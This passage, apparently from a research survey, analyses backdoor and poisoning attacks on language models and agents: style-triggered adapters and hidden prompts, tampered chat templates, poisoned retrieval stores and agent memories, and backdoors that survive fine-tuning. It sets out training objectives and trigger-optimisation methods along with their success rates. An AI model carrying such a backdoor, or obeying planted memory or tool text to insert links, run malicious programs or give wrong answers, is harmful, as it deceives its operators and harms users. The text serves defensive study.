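ELBA-Bench compared attacks that differed in both their triggers and how the attacker planted them. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same triggers and target for its attack, BadStyle, with a hidden system prompt and with PEFT.

In the BadStyle scenario, a company adopts a model from a third-party platform to summarise and answer customer-support tickets. The provider is the attacker and has put the backdoor into either a LoRA adapter or a system prompt that the company can't see. The attacker then files a ticket containing text in a particular style. The model writes its normal reply and adds a sentence directing the reader to a website. An employee may send that reply to a customer or store it for reuse.

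Anyone can file a support ticket, so the attacker has the second route into the prompt that a seller of BadChain prompts would need.

The triggers are six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal, and a step-by-step structure. Llama 3.1 rewrote ordinary text in each style to make the poisoned examples. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also used a fixed word, a fixed sentence, and a general rewrite by GPT-3.5. An untouched model is very unlikely to add the attacker's exact sentence, so the high no-attack baselines that Shen and colleagues found for style triggers are not a concern here.

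There are seven victim models, but Wei and colleagues didn't run both attacks on all of them.

| Test | Hidden prompt | PEFT |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying news articles and encyclopedia entries | All seven models | None |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | None | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, DeepSeek-14B |
| Support tickets | Phi-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, DeepSeek-14B |

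The seventh model, DeepSeek-32B, appears only in the classification tests. Phi-4 on support tickets is therefore the only case that allows a direct comparison.

In classification, the hidden prompt worked well with most styles. The average ASR on news articles was 96.7% with the biblical style and 99.0% with the Shakespearean. These scores seem to include inputs already in the target class, because the percentages are possible with test sets of 800 articles and 1,400 entries but not with the smaller sets that would remain without that class. If they do, a trigger with no effect would score 25% on news, which makes little difference to scores this high.

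### The auxiliary loss

For the PEFT attack, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 500 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, with a poisoning rate of 20%. The desired output for a poisoned example is the normal reply y followed by the attacker's sentence w.

Ordinary training gives every token in the output the same weight. If the normal reply has n tokens and the added sentence has L, the sentence accounts for a fraction L/(n + L) of the tokens. For a 12-token sentence after a 300-token reply, that is less than 4%. The model can achieve a low loss by writing good replies and rarely adding the sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore added two terms to the usual objective:

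φ′ = arg min over φ of { (1 − α) · Clean + α · Backdoor + λ₁ · Force + λ₂ · Suppress }

Force = average of −log p(wᵢ | x̂, y, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) over the poisoned examples and the L tokens of w

Suppress = average of −log(1 − p(wᵢ | x, y, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)) over the clean examples and the L tokens of w

Here φ is the adapter's parameters, x is an ordinary input, x̂ is an input in the trigger style, and p is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the attacker's sentence. The constants α, λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms. Force is large when the model is unlikely to add the sentence after a triggered input. It averages over L tokens instead of n + L, so a long reply doesn't dilute it. Suppress is large when the model is likely to add the sentence after an ordinary input.

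The table gives ASRs on general instructions, in percent, averaged over the six styles. The last column comes from a later experiment in which Wei and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times. They don't state the loss or the test set for those runs, but the scores strongly suggest that they used the auxiliary loss and tested on the same general instructions.

| Model | Ordinary loss | Auxiliary loss | Ten-run average |
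|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.1 | 95.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.9 | 85.2 | 72.7 |
| Phi-4 | 71.4 | 91.9 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 77.7 | 90.4 | 82.8 |

Wei and colleagues report an average gain of about 30 points from the auxiliary loss, but much of it comes from Llama 3.1, which gained 71. The other three models gained between 13 and 21. On Llama 3.1, the Shakespearean style, which they highlight, rose from 11.0% to 94.0%, and the step-by-step style rose even more, from 1.5% to 94.0%. The false trigger rate also rose in some cases, such as from 1% to 13% for the legal style on Llama 3.1. The researchers added both terms at once, so the results don't show how much each one contributes.

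The ten-run averages are lower than the main results for 22 of the 24 combinations of model and style. The largest gap is for the informal style on Llama 3.1, where ASR is 90.5% in the main results and 49.3% over ten runs. If the main results came from typical runs, they should fall below the ten-run average about as often as above it. Either the researchers reported some of their better runs or the settings differed. A provider can also train several adapters and publish only the best, so the higher figures may still be realistic for this attacker, but they are too high as estimates for a single training run.

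### Phi-4 on support tickets

The adapter's training data and the examples in the hidden prompt both came from Alpaca rather than support tickets, so the tickets test whether the backdoor carries over to a use the attacker hadn't seen. The next table gives the results for Phi-4, with ASR and the false trigger rate (FTR) in percent. METEOR measures response quality from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies closer to a reference reply. Without an attack, Phi-4 scored 0.314.

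| Trigger | ASR, prompt | FTR, prompt | METEOR, prompt | ASR, PEFT | FTR, PEFT | METEOR, PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 31.5 | 0.0 | 0.281 | 97.0 | 1.5 | 0.304 |
| Poetic | 30.5 | 3.0 | 0.279 | 99.0 | 17.0 | 0.319 |
| Shakespearean | 23.0 | 1.0 | 0.276 | 94.0 | 0.5 | 0.302 |
| Informal | 29.5 | 6.0 | 0.281 | 81.5 | 9.5 | 0.289 |
| Legal | 35.5 | 0.5 | 0.274 | 97.5 | 13.0 | 0.324 |
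| Step-by-step | 41.0 | 0.5 | 0.284 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 0.298 |
| Fixed word | 36.5 | 2.5 | 0.283 | 86.5 | 2.0 | 0.292 |
| Fixed sentence | 33.5 | 0.0 | 0.282 | 89.5 | 2.0 | 0.341 |
| General rewrite | 19.5 | 5.5 | 0.274 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 0.242 |

PEFT had a higher ASR than the hidden prompt with every trigger. Across the six styles, its ASR averaged 92.6%, compared with 31.8% for the hidden prompt. Its false trigger rate was also higher, averaging 8.7% against 1.8%, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap in ASR. The exception is the general rewrite, where the PEFT backdoor added the sentence to 86.5% of ordinary tickets, so it had learned little about the trigger.

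Phi-4 probably struggled with the hidden prompt because it often failed to carry out the rule while writing a reply, rather than because it failed to recognise the styles. Its ASR was only 36.5% even with a fixed word, which requires no sense of style. GPT-3.5 had an even stranger failure. With the Shakespearean style, its ASR was 3.0% on tickets but must have been at least 92% on news, where the seven models averaged 99.0%.

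The two attacks on Phi-4 still differ in more than where the backdoor is stored. The hidden prompt names the style and gives six examples, three of them triggered, while the adapter was trained on hundreds. The ticket results for PEFT also seem to come from adapters trained with the auxiliary loss, which has no counterpart in the prompt attack. With the ordinary loss, Phi-4's average ASR was 71.4% on general instructions, so PEFT's ASR on the tickets would probably still have been higher than the prompt attack's, but by a smaller margin.

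The hidden prompt might also have done better without its triggered examples, judging by Zhang and colleagues' results from combining examples with a rule. Wei and colleagues didn't test the rule alone.

Replies under the hidden prompt scored lower on quality than Phi-4's normal replies, while PEFT scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than that baseline. BadStyle, like ELBA-Bench, includes no clean adapter or comparable harmless prompt, so the backdoor's effect cannot be separated from that of the fine-tuning or the longer prompt.

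### Results on the other models

The hidden prompt worked much better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. The average ASR over the six styles was 83.5% on GPT-4 and 69.0% on GPT-3.5, and the biblical style reached 90.0% on GPT-4. No style had a false trigger on GPT-4 in 200 ordinary tickets, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%. GPT-3.5 had more false triggers, with a rate of 26.5% for the legal style.

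With PEFT, the biblical style had an ASR of at least 97.0% and a false trigger rate of at most 2.5% on all four models. These results cannot be compared directly with the hidden prompt's 90.0% ASR on GPT-4, because the models are different. On Phi-4, the only model that received both attacks, the biblical style's ASR was 65.5 points higher with PEFT than with the hidden prompt. The gap could be different on GPT-4, because the gain from changing the weights depends on how well the model would have obeyed a prompt, and GPT-4 may follow a hidden rule much more reliably than Phi-4 does.

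The biblical style was also the most favourable for PEFT. On Llama 3.1, the legal style had an ASR of 90.0% on tickets but a false trigger rate of 73.5%, up from 13.0% on general instructions. On DeepSeek-14B, the false trigger rate for the step-by-step style rose from 6.5% to 36.5%. Support tickets are often formal and orderly, so ordinary ones may resemble these styles more than Alpaca's instructions do. An attacker who doesn't know where a model will be used can't easily predict how often such a backdoor will fire by accident.

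### What the provider controls

Both versions of BadStyle require a malicious provider. A provider who can ship a hidden system prompt with an open model can usually ship a poisoned adapter too, and on Phi-4 the adapter would be the better choice. A provider who uses the prompt version could therefore usually have altered the weights, whereas the builder of a customised assistant can't. Both count as frozen-model attackers, but the provider has far more control.

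The attack also requires the prompt to stay hidden from the customer. When the provider runs the model as a service, the customer sees only the replies, but a customer who runs a downloaded model can record the full text that reaches it, so the prompt stays secret only if nobody checks. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 apply only to hosted services, because an outside provider can build a service on those models but can't distribute their weights.

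### Instructions hidden in chat templates

Attackers can also distribute a hidden instruction with an open model by changing its chat template, the small program that formats each conversation. Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, and with and without the trigger.

In the first test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers to factual questions. Accuracy averaged 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger, and changed little with only the trigger or only the altered template. With both, it fell to 14.8%. In the second test, the instruction was to include the attacker's web address. The average attack success rate was about 91% when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 68% when the model had to encode it. None of the models produced the address in any of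 the three control conditions. The paper's summary reports success rates above 80%, which is true of the first two versions but not the third.

The visible web address is similar to BadStyle's target, and even Phi-4-mini, a smaller relative of Phi-4, included it 77% of the time. The tests used different questions and prompts, but a template should also work better because a text search finds the trigger, whereas with BadStyle's hidden prompt the model has to recognise the trigger and then follow the rule. However, a simple search can find a phrase but not a writing style. Fogel and colleagues used phrases that users might naturally include in a request, so the attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger.

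These tests also give better evidence about model size than the BadChain experiments, because they include several sizes from the same model families. Accuracy under the first attack fell from 19.2% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.2% for one with 70 billion. It fell from 17.2% to 2.0% between the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5, and from 11.0% to 4.6% between the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. Every intermediate size fits the trend.

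The trend doesn't hold for every instruction. When the address had to be encoded, the 1B Llama model succeeded 80% of the time and the 8B model never did. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, still answered 67.6% of the factual questions correctly under the first attack. Fogel and colleagues say that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, but acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link.

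In *BadTemplate*, Wang and colleagues rely on the model to detect the trigger. They tested six open and three closed models on five datasets and report ASRs of up to 100%, but a maximum gives little idea of the typical result. The closed models also fit the threat model poorly, since an outsider can't replace the template that a company uses on its own servers.

Open models are more exposed because many people download them from someone other than the developer. Developers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers compress them into smaller files that run on ordinary computers. According to Fogel and colleagues, in April 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in the most popular of these formats, each of which can carry its own template. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system.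 LM Studio, which makes software for running such models, said that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting what they download.

The attacker here is a redistributor who has the full weights and could fine-tune them before compressing them. An attacker who uses a template attack, like BadStyle's hidden prompt, therefore chooses to leave the weights unchanged. Altering a template takes less effort, but a victim can check it more easily by comparing it line by line with the developer's published template. Compression changes the weights even in an untampered copy, so a simple comparison with the original wouldn't reveal whether somebody had also trained in a backdoor.

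## Backdoors in agents: poisoned plans, memories and tools against poisoned weights

An agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task by choosing a step, calling a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reading the result and choosing the next step. With BadStyle's hidden prompts and the altered chat templates, the attacker's instruction was in place before the conversation began. An agent keeps reading new text as it works, much of it written by outsiders, which gives an attacker who can't change the weights or the system prompt more ways to attack it.

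### Why poisoned text comes back

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, write the agent's loop as three operations and an update. At step t, q is the user's request, xₜ is the text the model can see, and sₜ is the program's other internal data:

pₜ = Plan(q, xₜ, sₜ)

mₜ = Memory(q, xₜ, sₜ, pₜ)

oₜ = Tool(q, xₜ, sₜ, pₜ, mₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ∪ {pₜ, mₜ, oₜ}

The last line adds the plan, the retrieved memories and the tool's output to the text for the next step. If the agent reads a web page containing a malicious sentence at step 3, that sentence stays in the model's input at step 4 and later steps. The model may also copy the sentence into its plan or save it in long-term memory, and the sentence can then return in another session, even after the original page is gone.

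Repetition can turn a weak attack into a strong one. If the model obeys the attacker's sentence with probability r at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in n steps is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 5% and 20 steps, that is 64%. Real steps aren't independent, since a model that has ignored a sentence once will probably ignore it again. An attack that needs every step to succeed becomes less likely to work as the number of steps grows. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, five steps all succeed only 59% of the time. An agent's attack success rate therefore depends on whether the experimenter counts steps, tasks or whole runs.

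A poisoned memory and a poisoned model can lead to the same harmful action, but they leave different evidence and need different repairs, as Matsuoka notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In either case, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. For example, a poisoned model on a computer with no network connection can't send files to an attacker. Matsuoka adds that testing a model in a chat window isn't enough to certify it for use in an agent, because the trigger may be something only a tool would return.

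### A backdoor in the agent's model

In *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), the attacker publishes a poisoned model and waits for people to build agents on it. The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using two parameter-efficient methods and at most 500 poisoned examples. They distinguish active triggers, which the attacker types into the agent's instructions, from passive ones, which the attacker leaves somewhere the agent will look.

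| Task | Trigger | Target behaviour | ASR over models and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands on a Linux computer | Active: a phrase in the user's instruction | Download and run a malicious program | 85% to 100% |
| Navigating websites | Passive: a button in the page | Click the button | 91.4% to 100% |
| Shopping online | Passive: a product on the site | Buy the product | 94.4% to 100% |

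The same triggers never produced the target behaviour in models without the poisoned fine-tuning, and the poisoned models never produced it on ordinary tasks. A passive trigger solves the problem BadChain's attacker had in getting a trigger into someone else's prompt, since anyone who can list a product on a shopping site can put the trigger in front of the agent. A frozen-model attacker could use the same listing, but would have to write an instruction there and hope that the model obeyed it, whereas the product alone is enough to trigger the trojaned model.

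Wang and colleagues report poisoning 50% of the training data, but their main results for one model, ChatGLM3-6B, are identical to those they list elsewhere for a 100% poisoning rate. They may have used half the dataset for the attack and poisoned all of that half. Both rates are far above the 0.5% that was enough to make code-writing models insert malicious code.

Lower poisoning rates were sometimes enough here too. With 20% of the data poisoned, QLoRA still gave an ASR of 100% on all three tasks. The other PEFT method, AdaLoRA, gave 91.2% on navigation, 86.1% on shopping and only 35% on Linux commands. The higher figures matter more because this attacker chooses the training method.

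Every ASR on the Linux task is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a small test of about 20 cases. For 17 successes in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 64% to 95%. Zero false triggers in 20 ordinary tasks would be compatible with a true false-trigger rate as high as 16%. The difference from the unattacked models is still far too large to be chance.

### Poisoning what the agent looks up

An attacker can poison a source that the agent consults without changing the model's weights. A typical retrieval system converts the query and each stored text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then gives the model the k texts whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Poisoned text has no effect unless it is among those k texts.

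Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, split the problem in two. Their attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, and writes texts that the system will retrieve for that question and that will lead the model to that answer. Each text P joins two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

The poisoned text has two parts, S and I. I is a short false passage, written by another LLM, that supports the wrong answer. S makes the whole text similar to the question. If the attacker knows nothing about the retrieval system, S is a copy of the question. If the attacker has the system's parameters, they can search for an S that brings the text's vector closer to the question's. The attacker needs no access to the LLM that writes the answer.

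On one set of questions (NQ), the attack worked best with both parts. The system nearly always retrieved texts that contained only the question, but they produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. The false passages alone made up about half of the retrieved texts and had an ASR of 69%. With both parts, the ASR was 97%. On another set, HotpotQA, the false passages were similar enough to the questions to work without the question text (S).

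Zou and colleagues added five texts per question to a store of 2.7 million, a poisoning rate of about 0.0002%. But the system passed only five texts to the model for each question, and about 96% of those were the attacker's. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. That condition may be too strict, but Zou and colleagues also found that the ASR fell when the system retrieved more than five texts and clean ones filled the extra places. The share of poison in the retrieved text is therefore a better guide to an attack's strength than its share of the store.

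PoisonedRAG ties its effect to particular questions, so it is a backdoor only if the question counts as the trigger. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a trigger designed to work with any request. The agents it attacks keep records of earlier tasks and retrieve similar ones as demonstrations. The attacker adds a few records that pair an ordinary request containing the trigger with a harmful solution. When a user's request contains the trigger, the agent should retrieve these records and imitate them.

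An odd word in a long request may hardly change its vector, in which case the agent retrieves its usual records. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a trigger t that moves every request to the same unusual region:

t* = arg min over t of { −Distance(t) + λ · Spread(t) }

Distance(t) is the average distance between the vectors of triggered requests and the centres of the main groups of ordinary ones. Spread(t) is the average distance of the triggered requests from their own mean. A low total means that triggered requests lie close together and far from everything else, so their nearest neighbours are the poisoned records, and ordinary requests rarely come near those records. The trigger must also read fairly naturally and make the harmful action likely.

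The trigger search uses the embedding model's parameters, although triggers found on one embedding model often worked on others. The attacker must also be able to add records and get the trigger into a request.

The researchers compared the optimised triggers with BadChain's. Averaged over three agents, two LLMs and two kinds of retriever, every retrieved record was poisoned in 81% of cases with the optimised triggers and in 27% with BadChain's. A trigger that works well in a fixed prompt can fail in a memory system because the demonstrations that explain it never reach the model.

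### Success at each stage

Chen and colleagues report average success rates of 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for the harmful action once retrieval has succeeded, and 62.6% for the final effect, such as a collision. In their summary they claim an average ASR above 80%, but only the retrieval rate is that high. They also give the poisoning rate as below 0.1%. This is true for the driving agent (20 of 23,000 records) and the question-answering agent (4 of 10,000), but not for the health-records agent, where 2 of 700 records, or nearly 0.3%, were poisoned.

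For the driving agent with GPT-3.5 and one kind of retriever, retrieval succeeded 80.0% of the time, and the harmful action followed in 68.5% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives 54.8%, close to the 56.8% rate for the final effect.

The health-records agent running on Llama 3 is different. With one retriever, the rates were 96.7% for retrieval, 7.7% for the action and 68.9% for the final effect. If the effect depended on the action, its rate could hardly have exceeded 11%. The same agent failed 67.2% of its tasks without an attack, so most of the final effects recorded may be ordinary failures. The attack columns in the results table are blank for unattacked agents, and those figures would show whether this is the case.

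A multi-step agent can also be harder to poison than a system that searches once. Zou and colleagues tried PoisonedRAG on an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. Its ASRs on three question sets were 72%, 58% and 52%, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for a single search. They don't explain the drop, but one likely reason is that the agent writes its own search queries, while the attacker fitted the poisoned texts to the user's original question. Several searches also give the agent more chances to find correct text.

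### Seven attacks in one framework

Separate papers tested these attacks on different agents. Feng and colleagues set out to compare seven of them in one framework, on agents that answer questions, write code, drive a simulated car and use websites. They classify BadChain and BadAgent as attacks on planning; PoisonedRAG, AgentPoison and TrojanRAG as attacks on memory; and AdvAgent and DemonAgent as attacks on tools.

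The BadChain results, in percent, show how much a score can depend on the task. A dash means the model wasn't in the web test.

| Model | Coding | Questions | Driving | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.04 | 16.53 | 13.72 | 97.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.67 | 26.09 | 48.54 | 98.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.12 | 23.91 | 57.66 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.37 | 23.92 | 43.52 | – |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.34 | 23.91 | 58.29 | – |

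Against BadChain, Claude looks almost immune on coding and almost defenceless on the web, while GPT-4o-mini is vulnerable on coding and immune on the web. A single number therefore can't express either model's resistance to the attack. The other five attacks that Feng and colleagues ran on the web task all scored 0 against Claude, though three of them scored above 95% against Gemini. Feng and colleagues don't explain these extremes. Where an attack failed, the model may have resisted it, or the poisoned text may not have reached the model in a usable form. Their framework logs every step, so counting the runs in which the text arrived could help distinguish these explanations.

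The averages that they report for families of models leave out the web task. Adding it changes the picture considerably for Claude:

| Family | Attacks on | Average ASR reported | Average with the web task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Planning | 10.43 | 32.2 |
| Claude | Memory | 54.82 | 41.1 |
| Claude | Tools | 23.07 | 17.3 |
| GPT | Planning | 43.58 | 37.4 |
| GPT | Memory | 77.97 | 67.6 |
| GPT | Tools | 60.28 | 52.2 |

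Memory attacks still score highest in both families, but for Claude their lead over planning attacks shrinks from 44 points to 9. The families also faced different attacks. Feng and colleagues ran BadAgent only on open models, where it did badly, and its scores lower the planning averages for DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek's reported average is 27.84%, but for BadChain alone it is 41.7%, about the same as for GPT.

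The paper's summary presents the three GPT averages as rates of "trigger persistence", but they are exactly the mean ASRs of the planning, memory and tool attacks on the two GPT models, excluding the web task. ASR doesn't measure how many steps the trigger persisted or show whether it moved from memory into a plan. An attack that succeeds at the first step and leaves no trace would raise this rate as much as one that recurs twenty times.

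The accuracy figures also have problems. Feng and colleagues define accuracy under attack as success on the same triggered runs they use for the ASR. For GPT-4o-mini under PoisonedRAG, the question-answering ASR is 91.30% and the accuracy is 56.28%. An answer can't normally be both correct and the attacker's wrong one, so the two figures should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to about 148%. Most likely, the accuracy is ordinary clean accuracy, measured on runs without the trigger. A lenient checker that accepts any answer mentioning the right one could also produce the overlap.

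One of their examples of an attack that leaves accuracy intact is wrong. They report that Kimi K2 answered 73.77% of questions correctly under AgentPoison, compared with 71.25% without an attack. Their table lists 56.39% for AgentPoison, a loss of about 15 points, and 73.77% for AdvAgent. Other results support the general claim. For example, Claude's coding agent had an ASR of 86.52% under AgentPoison, and its accuracy was 85.40%, up from 75.80% without the attack.

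### A weight attack without poisoned weights?

BadAgent is the only attack in the framework that fine-tunes the agent's language model in its original form, so it could have provided a direct comparison between poisoned weights and poisoned text in agents. Its ASR on the five open models ranged from 7.49% to 27.47% and averaged 16%, while the ASR in the original experiments' main results never fell below 85%.

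This is probably because Feng and colleagues tested it without changing any weights. They describe every attack as a wrapper around the planning, memory or tool component that leaves the other components unchanged. For planning attacks, including BadAgent, they say they put the trigger into the plan or a similar intermediate text. They describe no poisoned training set, adapter or fine-tuning settings for any of the models, one of which has 671 billion parameters.

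This is an inference, and it could be wrong. They ran BadAgent only on open models and list it as needing white-box access, which would make sense if they had trained the models. Their public code could show which is right. If they did leave the weights alone, low scores would be expected, because the trigger had no effect in the original tests on models without the poisoned fine-tuning.

The 16% average is therefore poor evidence that agents resist poisoned weights, or that poisoned memories are the stronger attack. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* also reports ASRs above 94% for backdoored tool-using models, which suggests that weight attacks can be strong. A fair test would run the same agent once with a poisoned adapter and once with a poisoned memory, keeping the trigger, tools and target action the same. It would also need a clean adapter as a control.

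### Newer models and later sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence on poisoned text to newer models but tests no trojaned ones. The study gave agents a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session. The attacker added text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and did nothing afterwards. In later sessions, the text could affect the agent only through its memory.

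The attack is closer to a stored prompt injection than to a backdoor, because the text describes a standing rule and needs no separate trigger. An attacker could make the rule conditional, but the conditional rule would have to survive the same processing. The experiments are useful here because they measure each stage that a poisoned memory has to pass.

The researchers compared five memory systems. Some keep whole sessions as notes, while others extract short facts or build a graph of relations. An LLM first improved the attacker's text for each system, using feedback from a separate test environment. The table gives the results, in percent, for GPT-5.6 Luna on tasks from a single domain.

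| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 100 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 64.1 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

The share of later tasks affected equals the rate at which the memory system retrieves the poisoned text times the rate at which the agent then obeys it. Graphiti stored the text every time but returned it in fewer than a third of later tasks, because it gives the agent short facts about relations and often omits the instruction. The same LLM with the same tools can be several times more vulnerable with one memory system than with another.

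With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attack in the session where it first read the text in 19.4% of runs, and in at least one later session in 71.0% of runs. A test that stopped after the first session would therefore have missed most of the runs in which the attack succeeded. The agent also created new poisoned entries. When it obeyed the text, it could save a record of what it had done, and that record could later serve as a precedent. In 62.8% of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved poison, at least one of the poisoned entries dated from after the original insertion. These figures come much closer to measuring persistence than the averages in *BackdoorAgent* do.

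The improved texts gained more from being persuasive than from being easier to find. With Letta, the retrieval rate rose from 64.9% to 72.2%, while the rate at which the agent obeyed the texts once retrieved rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

Yang and colleagues then tried the texts written for GPT-5.6 Luna on three other models. With Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the poisoned text in every later task but followed it in only 15.1%. With Memora, GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attack in 48.7% of later tasks, compared with 29.8% for Luna. The texts weren't tuned for these models, so the lower scores may understate what an attacker could achieve.

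A memory full of ordinary material weakens the attack. In another test, the agents began with about 48 harmless conversations in memory and then worked on tasks from all four domains. The attack affected none of Letta's tasks. Memora had the highest rate, at 5.3% of later tasks, but the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of its runs. If each task had carried an independent 5.3% risk, about 59% of runs of these lengths would have been affected, so the successes were clustered in some runs. The rate per run is the one that matters when a single success is enough to cause harm, such as an unauthorised transfer from a customer's bank account.

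## What remains of an attack after the system is changed

How long a backdoor lasts depends on whether the attacker put it in text or in the model's weights, and on what the system's owner changes afterwards. The table shows the expected effect of five such changes on each kind of attack.

| Change | Frozen-model attack | Trojaned-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the poisoned text | Ends, unless the system has saved a copy | Continues, because training is already over |
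| Rewrite the prompt | Ends if the poison was in the rewritten part | Continues, unless the trigger was in the rewritten part |
| Replace the model | Continues if the new model also obeys the text | Ends, unless the new model shares the poisoned weights or data |
| Fine-tune on clean data | The text remains, but the model may obey it more or less often | May fade or survive |
| Repair the weights | The text remains | Ends if the repair works |

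### Deleted text and rewritten prompts

Deleting the poisoned demonstrations from a prompt returns the attack success rate to its no-attack baseline, because the model then computes exactly what it would have computed without the attack.

An agent with a memory is harder to clean. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues write the text that an agent recalls in session t as

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Mₜ₋₁ is the memory left by the previous session, xₜ is the new task, and ρ (rho) is the retrieval method. The document that carried the poison doesn't appear in the formula, so deleting it has no effect once the memory holds a copy.

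*Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks in which outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save false memories about their users. Memory systems summarise, update and discard their entries, which could accidentally remove the poison. *MemPoison* (2026) tested this with 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation after the injection, and reports that the ASR stayed high under all three operations. Summarising lowered the agent's ordinary accuracy from 0.93 to 0.81, so routine upkeep can damage useful memories while leaving a malicious one in place.

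A user who notices the bad behaviour may tell the agent to stop. The correction is added to the current prompt, but the memory stays in storage. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) therefore counts an attack as resistant if the agent relapses in later tasks after an explicit correction. A test that ended with the corrected reply would wrongly count the agent as repaired.

Rewriting the prompt usually does little to weaken an attack on a trojaned model. BadStyle's adapters were trained on general instructions and still worked on support tickets. ITBA, the ELBA-Bench attack whose trigger is the whole instruction, is an exception. A developer who writes a new instruction removes the trigger, but the backdoor stays in the adapter and would work again if somebody restored the old wording.

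### A replaced model

Switching to a model with a separate origin removes a backdoor that was in the old model's weights. However, two seemingly unrelated downloads can descend from the same poisoned base model, and a developer who retrains from scratch may reuse the poisoned dataset.

Poisoned text can remain after the model is replaced and even work better on the new one. For example, one set of texts in *MemoryDojo* affected more of the later tasks on GPT-5.4-mini than on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model they were written for. An upgrade could have the same effect if the new model follows instructions more faithfully. Replacing the model normally removes an altered chat template, because the new model comes with its own.

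### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning leaves poisoned text where it was, though it may change how often the model obeys that text, which ELBA-Bench didn't test.

Trojaned models don't always keep their backdoors through later training. The backdoors that researchers planted during pretraining didn't persist through supervised fine-tuning, while BadAgent's backdoors survived training on clean data. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that a backdoor for writing insecure code stayed active through safety training by reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites this result and examines whether backdoors also persist in software-engineering agents, which go through clean fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks.

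Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, propose measuring survival directly:

Persistence = ASR after later training / ASR when the attacker released the model

Researchers planted backdoors in three small models through SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. A simulated victim then fine-tuned each model on clean SST-2 reviews to try to remove the backdoor. Next, the victim trained the model on programming and mathematics problems, mixing in some clean reviews so that it wouldn't forget the original task. The attacker had no control over this later training.

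Each cell below gives the ASR in percent at release, after the cleanup, and after the training on other tasks. Cui and colleagues designed P-Trojan, their own attack, to persist.

| Backdoor | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, fixed trigger | 100 → 70 → 10 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| BadNets, trigger optimised for initial success | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
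| BadEdit | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

The BadNets backdoors mostly faded, and a perfect attack success rate (ASR) at release poorly predicted how much would remain. On the 1.5B model, the optimised trigger's ASR fell from 100% to 4% after the cleanup, then rose to 17% during training on unrelated tasks. If that rise is not a quirk of one run, a victim who tested only after the cleanup would have missed the backdoor's partial return.

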